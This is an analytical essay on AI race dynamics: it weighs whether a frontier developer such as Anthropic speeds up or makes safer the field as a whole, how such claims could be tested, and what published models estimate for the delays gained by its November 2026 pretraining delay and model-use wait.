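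The model in *Racing to the precipice* gives every team the same values, so it leaves out the difference between developers that matters most to Anthropic's defenders. A company that didn't mind who built safe AI would have an enmity near zero and would take full precautions even with a tiny lead. Anthropic's enmity may depend on the rival. Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not build AI first, which would count as high enmity towards them. The model's teams also choose their precautions only once, and they can't publish safety methods or agree to slow down. The paper is therefore good evidence that adding a similar competitor is dangerous, but weak evidence about adding one that changes how the others behave.

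The 2013 model's result about information is particularly sensitive to these assumptions. In that model, knowing more is dangerous because teams that discover the race is close cut their precautions. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can watch and respond to each other over time, and hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain. A firm that can conceal its progress for longer can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes breaking a truce more tempting. The newer result is more relevant to companies that hope to slow down together, and it favours letting outsiders see what each company has built. However, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) predicts that racing will promote secrecy and take time and resources away from safety.

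*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers a little evidence about how people behave in such races. Paired participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but raised their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%. The researchers predicted that choices would differ between the two higher levels, but they found no significant difference. Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so, a result that held across several analyses. Falling behind seemed to have a similar effect, but it was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. The researchers hadn't planned these comparisons, and the players risked only their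 own winnings, not everybody's lives. Still, the results are some evidence against the view that companies will naturally become careful once the danger is high enough.

### When every developer makes the same argument

Each frontier company can argue that the others will build powerful AI anyway, that it is more careful than they are, and that it can do more good by leading. But they can't all be the most careful, and only one at a time can have the benefit of leading. Every company that tries to lead also speeds up the field.

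The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects to this reasoning by appealing to the Golden Rule and Kant's ethics, which he takes to mean treating others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same. He argues that the crude nationalist case for racing and the thoughtful one made by people worried about safety amount in practice to the same claim, that we are the good guys and so should accelerate before the bad guys become dangerous. Since most people in most conflicts believe they are the good guys, nearly everyone could use this rule to justify racing.

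Buterin was answering the blogger Scott Alexander, who in November 2026 criticized the view that worried companies should stop and worried employees should resign, whether or not anyone else does. Alexander called this view SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness". His first choice is a pause that everyone agrees to, including governments, and his second is a pause among the companies that take alignment seriously. But he thinks the first will probably fail, and that people should then want the most careful companies to be in front. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply to Buterin, in which he accepts that the careful companies might also fail to agree.

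Alexander has a good answer to the charge that everyone could reason as he does. A careful company's argument can be true even if a reckless company can use the same one. If rivals will go ahead anyway, the world may well be safer with one careful company at the frontier than with none. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that people should prepare for the failure of a global pause and calls this Alexander's strongest point. But he doubts that resignations and warnings do much harm to the fallback plan, and expects reasonable ones to help it on balance.

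Outsiders can't easily tell which company is the careful one. In a 2023 comment that Matuschak quotes, Oliver Habryka said that Anthropic's plan relied on trusting its leaders, and that without such trust the company was only "adding another player to an AI arms race". Gan's model suggests how much another player could matter. With two laboratories, the last stage of AI development takes about 28 months and carries a 53% risk of catastrophe. With three it takes 18 months with a risk of 75%, and with four or five it takes less than 15 months with a risk of 81%. Under a common rule that set the pace for all of them, it would take 69 months and the risk would be 6%. Gan fitted the model to that three-laboratory scenario, so the levels are assumptions and only the comparisons are results. Like the 2013 model, it also assumes that every laboratory has the same goals. Even so, a rule for all the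 laboratories achieves far more in the model than one laboratory can by holding back. This explains how each company can be right that stopping alone would do little, even though all of them would be better off slowing down.

Many people inside the companies appear to agree. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the United States government to back international work on the technical and political means to "deliberately pace the frontier". They worried that automated AI research could accelerate capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They wrote that companies and countries are under intense pressure not to slow down alone and lack the means to slow down together. The signatories include Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

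The statement partly supports the premise that somebody else will build powerful AI anyway, since people at competing companies report the same pressure. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. But the statement also shows that the pressure on each company comes largely from the others, many of whose senior staff want a way to slow down. This makes the race look less inevitable, and more like a situation in which each company continues because it expects the others to. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement helps to establish common knowledge that coordination may be needed, which companies in that situation lack. He also wanted laboratories to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

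The signatories asked for tools to make a slowdown possible, which is easier to support than a slowdown itself. They didn't promise to slow down, and most of them don't control their employers' plans. Someone who signed and went back to training the next model wasn't necessarily a hypocrite, but they can no longer say that the race will continue whatever anyone does.

A few critics think none of this should matter to a company that takes the danger seriously. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should unconditionally take every chance to delay or avoid doing so. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who offers to slow from 90 km/h to 85. That seems right if the company would otherwise be the one to cause the catastrophe. But if a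 rival would cause it a month later, stopping only spares the company from being responsible and delays the catastrophe by a month, unless its example persuades others to stop too.

A company could test whether pausing would persuade its rivals to pause too. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that one frontier company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume training if the pause doesn't lead others to pause. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than writing a definition for the whole industry. Irving warns that the condition for resuming would be hard to apply, because the company would have to judge from ambiguous signs whether rivals were following, and companies rarely act on such evidence. It would also lose some of its lead while it waited. But developers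 that justify their work by saying rivals would continue anyway have seldom tested that claim, and a company would give up far less by pausing this way than by stopping for good.

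## What would refute a field-level claim, and the evidence so far

An auditor with the right records can refute a claim about a company's own work, such as the share of its computing power that goes to safety. Amodei's claim that AI is less risky than it would be without Anthropic is much harder to check, because nobody can observe a world without Anthropic and we can only estimate what would have happened in it. The estimate depends heavily on displacement, meaning how much of the company's work others would have done in its absence, and a defender can assume whatever amount supports the claim.

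Suppose a company does 900 units of capability work, and its effect on safety makes up for 500 additional units of capability work in the field. If rivals do 100 extra units because of the company, the claim holds as long as others would have done at least 56% of the company's own capability work. If someone then shows that rivals did 300 extra units, the defender can reply that others would have done at least 78% of the company's work. At 450 extra units, the defender needs 94%, which is a high share but still hard to disprove. The claim fails regardless of that share only if rivals did more than 500 extra units.

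Critics are equally free to assume any size for the rivals' reaction. Even if others would have done 95% of the company's work anyway, a critic can still condemn the company by assuming that it led rivals to do 460 extra units.

A field-level claim can still be impossible to test when it includes numbers. In the comments on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's refusal to stop unilaterally, supposing that AI has roughly an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic builds it quickly, and 60% if another company does. The comparison is clear and has a stated baseline, but humanity will build powerful AI for the first time only once, and a single outcome can't show whether either percentage was right.

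### What the claim has to fix in advance

A field-level claim becomes testable when the person making it states three things before the evidence comes in. The first is the baseline, such as the company never having existed or having built more slowly. The second is the period, because almost any work counts as displaced if we wait long enough for somebody else to do it. The third is how large they expect displacement, rivals' reactions and safety spillover to be. These estimates can be ranges, but each must rule out some possible results, which "others would have done between 0% and 100% of our work" does not.

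A company could, for example, compare itself over 2027 and 2028 with a version of itself that never releases a model more capable than its rivals' best. It could predict that no rival will release a planned model more than a month early in response to its releases, and that at least three competitors will adopt two of five listed safety methods before any law requires them. It could also predict that when a rival matches one of its models, the rival will usually have started training the matching model before the company's release.

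That last prediction matters because how quickly rivals catch up is ambiguous evidence. If a rival matches a new model after three months, a defender can say that the rival would have got there anyway, and a critic can say that the release made it hurry. The date the rival's training run began helps to decide between them. A run that began before the release and kept to its schedule is evidence of displacement, but if the run began afterwards, or the rival moved staff and chips to finish it early, that is evidence of a reaction.

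If such predictions failed, the company that made them would have to give up its claim or openly replace it with a weaker one, though their success wouldn't prove that the world is safer. None of the frontier developers' statements quoted so far is this specific. The available evidence therefore bears on only parts of the argument for staying at the frontier, and most of it comes from work done for other purposes.

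### How rivals respond to a release

The most damaging evidence against a company's claim that it hardly speeds up its rivals would be a rival that changed its plans soon after one of the company's releases. The best-known case is Google's response to ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Google had demonstrated a conversational model, LaMDA, in May 2021 but hadn't opened it to the general public. Within a month of ChatGPT's release, the New York Times reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". Google announced a chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, decided in April to merge its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind, and introduced the merged laboratory's Gemini model in December.

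Bard is mostly evidence that Google released a product sooner, since Google already had the model behind it. The merger and Gemini are better evidence about capabilities. By Karen Hao's account, Google's leaders had rejected pooling computing power for one giant model, then adopted the plan after ChatGPT alarmed them. Such a reversal is about the strongest evidence of a reaction available without a company's internal records.

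So ChatGPT did speed up at least one rival, but how much depends on the baseline. If OpenAI had held back ChatGPT but changed nothing else, it would still have released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google might have become alarmed about fifteen weeks later than it did. If OpenAI had never existed, a different company could have alarmed Google much later.

Anthropic withheld its first Claude in 2022, which is a useful contrast because rivals had no product to respond to. If Anthropic had released it that summer and caused the same alarm as ChatGPT, the rush could have started up to half a year earlier. That estimate probably gives Anthropic too much credit, because few people had heard of the company and ChatGPT owed much of its success to free access. The case also supports the premise that somebody else will go ahead anyway, since OpenAI released a chatbot before the end of the year, which limited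 how much time one company's restraint could gain.

These are only two cases, and the companies differed in more than whether they released a model. A better test would cover many releases and compare rivals' schedules before and after each one. It would also have to account for anything that speeds up all developers. METR, a research organization that evaluates frontier models, estimated in November 2026 that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI systems doing AI research (summarized in Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). A rival that used to need six months for an advance of a certain size might now need three, even if it ignored Anthropic.

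Better records would make the test easier. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power and have an independent auditor verify the figures. In its example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capability research and 4% for other research. If every frontier company published such figures, anyone could see whether rivals shifted computing power into capability research in the weeks after a release. Increases at most rivals after most major releases would be hard to dismiss as coincidence, though an increase at one rival might be.

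### Which safety practices rivals have adopted

Safety spillover is easier to trace than displacement because companies publish their policies with dates. A claim of large spillover would be hard to defend if, by the end of the stated period, rivals had adopted only what the law required or what they had already planned.

Amodei's account of how recruits spread good practices doesn't yet allow such a check, because he calls the practice "X" and names no company or date. He also reports only that rivals became more interested, not that they adopted the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this mechanism but worries that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead a rival about how much they care about it. If the rival adopts the practice anyway, the spillover is real, but it may not last once the rival learns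 what its candidates actually care about.

The policies that tie stronger models to stronger protections have a better-documented history. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI announced in October that it was preparing its own policy and published the first version in December. Google DeepMind published its own in May 2024. This is the order we would expect if Anthropic influenced the other two.

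We might also expect this order if governments influenced all three. Britain asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before the international summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks of this kind, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before that meeting. METR had also helped develop the idea, so Anthropic wasn't its only source.

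These explanations can overlap. In October 2023 the British government published guidance for AI companies that included "responsible capability scaling", a phrase very close to the name of Anthropic's policy. If Anthropic's example shaped the guidance, some of its influence on rivals came through the government, and subtracting everything that governments asked for would remove some of that influence too. To tell the explanations apart, an investigator would need drafts, meeting records, or statements by the people who wrote the rivals' policies.

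Details that no government requested are more informative. In April 2025 OpenAI added a provision saying it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar exception in October 2024. The two companies may have responded separately to the same commercial pressure. But if OpenAI did take the idea from Anthropic, then developers can copy a leader's loopholes as well as its precautions.

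The evidence from later adopters is weaker, because some had made the Seoul promise and some governments now require such frameworks by law. A company that publishes a framework because the law requires it would probably have done so without Anthropic, unless Anthropic was responsible for the law.

Anthropic has begun to admit embedded evaluators with access like an employee's, which offers a clearer test of its effect on the field. Amodei notes that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence advocated similar steps across the industry. If rivals gave evaluators the same access before any law required it, that would count in Anthropic's favour, whereas brief visits with limited access would count against it.

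So far there is more evidence of agreement than of adoption. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to the September essay. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI echoed Amodei's call for guardrails after his second essay, in November. Statements like these commit a company to very little. Even a real slowdown at OpenAI would not by itself show Anthropic's influence, because RogerDearnaley also says that safety problems had already forced OpenAI to slow down by about six weeks that autumn. If that is right, the two companies' delays had separate causes, and OpenAI's doesn't count as spillover from Anthropic's.

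### How far one line of work moved the field

Another way to test a field-level claim is to estimate how much later advanced AI would have arrived without a particular piece of work. Paul Christiano's 2023 assessment of RLHF is a rare example of a researcher attempting this for work he had done himself.

His two estimates, a 2–5% rise in AI investment and a delay of one to four weeks if OpenAI hadn't released ChatGPT, are about the same size. If progress is proportional to investment, an extra 2–5% moves progress forward by one to three weeks if it lasts one year, and by four to ten weeks if it lasts four. If the extra money did three times as much as ordinary investment to bring dangerous systems closer, in line with Oliver Habryka's reply, the one-year figure becomes three to eight weeks.

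Christiano had two main reasons for his low estimate. He thought other companies would have built useful chatbots without RLHF by training on example dialogues. He also argued that withholding RLHF would have led people to underestimate what models could do. Progress would have slowed for a while, then become faster and more abrupt once people noticed, which would have undone some of the initial delay.

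People could check the first reason. In September 2021, months before OpenAI described its first instruction-following models trained with RLHF, Google researchers published FLAN, a model trained on written instructions and answers without RLHF. In May 2023, Meta researchers reported on LIMA, a model trained on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples, also without RLHF. In 65% of comparisons, people judged LIMA's answers to be as good as or better than those of an OpenAI model trained on human feedback.

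Both results support Christiano, though neither settles the dispute. LIMA appeared after ChatGPT, when people already knew what a good chatbot looked like, and people in the comparison judged the quality of single answers. Habryka was concerned about how much money and attention ChatGPT brought into the field, and an equally good model without ChatGPT's interface and publicity might have attracted much less. DeepMind's 2022 chatbot Sparrow is also weak evidence of displacement. DeepMind trained it with RLHF, but DeepMind researchers had helped write the 2017 paper that introduced this way of training on human preferences, so the company hadn't found the method independently.

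A developer who claims that a line of work barely sped up the field should be able to name others who were close to the same result by a separate route. If nobody else was within a year of it, the claim is probably wrong. Christiano and Habryka both made their estimates in hindsight, after taking sides on RLHF, which is a good reason to ask for such predictions in advance.

### Anthropic's November 2026 measures on both readings

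In November 2026 Anthropic took three steps that can look very different under the two readings. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that it moved more than 100 technical employees from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running trained models) to alignment projects. Anthropic also delayed pretraining by at least six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for capability research.

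On the firm-level reading, moving the staff is clearly an improvement. Suppose Anthropic had 300 people on safety and 1,500 on capabilities before the move. Safety gains 33% more people and capabilities loses 7%, so safety's share of the total rises from 17% to 22%. An auditor could confirm this and check a year later whether the people had stayed in their new jobs and whether Anthropic had replaced them in their old ones.

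Staff numbers are a weaker measure of capability work than they used to be, though. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* reports that by August 2026, AI systems were completing 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development work with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. A company whose AI agents do more of the research each month could move 100 people out of capabilities and still do more capability work than before.

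The pretraining delay hardly affects Anthropic's share of effort but does matter for adequacy. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time. He said no specific incident prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If training begins in January and the protections still fall short of that standard, Anthropic will have failed the adequacy test.

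One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the delay might just be the usual gap between training runs, which Anthropic would have spent on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that if the pause were a cover for racing ahead, someone at Anthropic would probably say so. The reply is plausible, but even a claim about a company's own schedule needs a baseline, in this case the schedule Anthropic had before it decided to wait, which outsiders can't see.

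On the field-level reading, the question is how much these measures change what happens across all developers. The published estimates cover the delay and the wait:

| Measure | Whose estimate | Milestone | Median or estimated delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
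| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |

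Anthropic has adopted only the six-week delay and the 14-day wait. The longer waits come from Amodei's proposal for a law that would bind every frontier company.

### Why the estimates differ

The pretraining delay achieves the least because delaying training builds up an "algorithmic overhang", as annawang (2026) points out in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*. Researchers keep finding better methods, so when the run starts it produces a better model than it would have on the original date. In the AI Futures Project's model, the six-week pretraining delay delays dangerous capabilities by only about 5–7% of that time.

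Amodei calls a six-week delay very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He is describing what Anthropic loses from the delay, whereas Lifland estimates what the field gains. If continuing research makes up for most of the lost time, the field gains much less than six weeks, but Anthropic also gives up much less than six weeks of its lead in reaching dangerous capabilities. It may still lose six weeks of sales from the new model.

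The wait has a different effect because it slows the process by which each model helps build the next. Suppose that AI does all the research and that better models double its speed every six months. Researchers using a model 14 days behind the newest would then work about 5% more slowly. If the speed doubled every month, the same 14 days would make them about 28% slower. A wait therefore slows research only a little at first and more as progress accelerates, so in these estimates the delay grows from about two weeks when AI research is automated to 37 days at superintelligence. The estimates differ mainly because they concern different milestones.

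Longer waits produce longer delays, but a little less than in proportion. A 60-day wait is 4.3 times as long as a 14-day wait, but Gould and Bostock found that it causes only 3.4 times as much delay. For the 14-day wait, Häggström got a higher figure than theirs, 84 days, by multiplying 14 by six generations of models and assuming no progress during the waits. He meant this as a generous upper estimate and still found it absurdly small.

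In the same family of models, limits on computing power could achieve much more. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, a rapid acceleration in which AI improves AI. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, a post from the same project, elifland and romeo (2026) explain that a cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has longer-term benefits. They would prefer to combine the two.

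All these figures are sensitive to how the models represent research. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted the AI Futures Project's model by separating two skills: predicting which small experiments will still work at a large scale, and judging whether a model with a better score is more useful in the real world. The second is harder to measure, so AI may learn it more slowly. If the second skill improves as fast as the first, AI that can outperform top experts arrives in June 2027. If it improves at a sixth of that rate, the date moves to February 2029. Changing this assumption moves the milestone by twenty months, whereas Anthropic's wait moves a similar one by four weeks.

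The four-week figure is still of some use because it comes from running the same model with and without the wait, and some errors affect both runs equally. But the wait causes the longest delay when AI progress quickly speeds up further progress, so someone who expects slower acceleration should expect a smaller delay.

### What the models assume about rivals

The estimates also assume that the company keeps waiting. For the 60–90-day version, Lifland assumed that the wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement, which he calls generous. Anthropic adopted its 14-day wait as an experiment. The wait applies to models that advance the frontier, so a series of small improvements might not trigger it.

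A field-level claim depends most on its assumption about other developers, because one company's delay carries over in full to the field only if nobody overtakes that company while it waits. Suppose the wait makes Anthropic reach a dangerous capability 37 days later than it otherwise would. If its nearest rival would have got there 90 days after Anthropic's original date, the capability reaches the world 37 days later. If the rival would have been only 10 days behind, the capability reaches the world 10 days later and the rival takes the lead. If the rival was ahead all along, the wait doesn't change when the capability reaches the world.

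Rivals may also respond by speeding up because they see a chance to get ahead, or by slowing down because they take the delay as permission to do so. Slowing the leaders can slow followers too. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in the United States would leave Chinese companies with worse models and methods to steal, and with less capable models whose outputs they can use to train their own (distillation). This requires all the leading American companies to slow down, because if only Anthropic does, Chinese companies can learn from OpenAI's models instead.

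The size of a lead is also open to argument. Amodei puts Chinese models at rarely more than 6–12 months behind the American frontier. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the more important American advantage is having about nine times China's computing power for AI, which will increasingly turn into faster research as AI does more of the work. If Parrack is right, a slowdown of a few months carries less risk of being overtaken by China than the gap between models suggests. This supports a rule that binds all American companies more than it supports Anthropic's decision to wait, because Anthropic's closest rivals are also American.

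Days of delay also don't measure the whole effect of moving staff to alignment. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving computing power from customers to safety research doesn't change when new capabilities arrive, but doing so early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is lower to begin with. Both results are within one percentage point of those from the best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research.

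So a company could make the field safer without delaying anything, if safety research lowers the danger as the model assumes. The laboratory in that model has no rivals. With rivals, the benefit would depend on whether they adopt what Anthropic's 100 reassigned employees find, and on how much computing power Anthropic gives those employees.

The claim that the November measures helped the field on balance would be false if Anthropic's next model sped up other developers by more than the measures slowed everyone down, unless the additional safety research made up for the difference. For the pretraining delay alone, the margin is small. The delay is supposed to gain 2–3 days, while Christiano's lowest estimate of the speedup from ChatGPT is one week. Few releases will cause as much alarm as ChatGPT did, but by that estimate a release with less than half its effect could still cancel out the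 delay.

The estimates are also far below the extra year or two that Amodei said would be valuable, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposals would not gain that much time. Even the 60-day wait yields about four months. Amodei describes the 14-day wait as a first small step, so he did not promise that it would gain a year or two by itself.

### Holding critics to the same tests

Critics who say that a company has sped up AI are also making a claim about how fast AI would have moved without that company, which nobody has observed. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic's racing induces others to race to superintelligence and also to improve their safety. This is plausible, and Amodei concedes part of it. But Mowshowitz doesn't say how much faster AI is moving because of Anthropic, and a speedup of a week would lead to a very different verdict than a speedup of a year.

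Karpf observes that Anthropic is winning the race and beating OpenAI, but a company can win without speeding up the field. If Anthropic's customers would otherwise have paid OpenAI for similar models, OpenAI would have had more money for capability research, and the field might have moved about as fast. The critic needs evidence that rivals did more capability research in total, or did it sooner, because of Anthropic.

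The claim that the field would have scaled up language models years later without Anthropic's founders has the same problem. Another company was already building bigger models: Microsoft announced one with 17 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) in February 2020, a few months before OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion. But Microsoft's researchers had already seen GPT-2, which some of Anthropic's founders had worked on at OpenAI. Whether Microsoft's model counts against the critics depends on whether their baseline removes only GPT-3 or everything the founders had done.

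A critic could also make a testable prediction, for example that rivals will bring forward models or move computing power into capability research more often after Claude releases that take the lead on independent rankings than after less impressive releases. If they don't, the critic should conclude that the reaction is small, or at least doesn't depend on who is ahead.

Both sides should also apply the same standard to evidence about who copied whom. OpenAI published its safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind published its own after eight months. Anthropic released Claude Code, a tool that lets a model write and run software on a programmer's computer, in February 2025. OpenAI released a similar tool within two months, and Google released one after four months. Common causes could explain either sequence, since governments were asking for safety policies in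 2023 and several companies' models had become good enough for such tools by 2025. But anyone who treats one sequence as proof of Anthropic's influence, whether to defend the company or to criticize it, has to accept the other as well.
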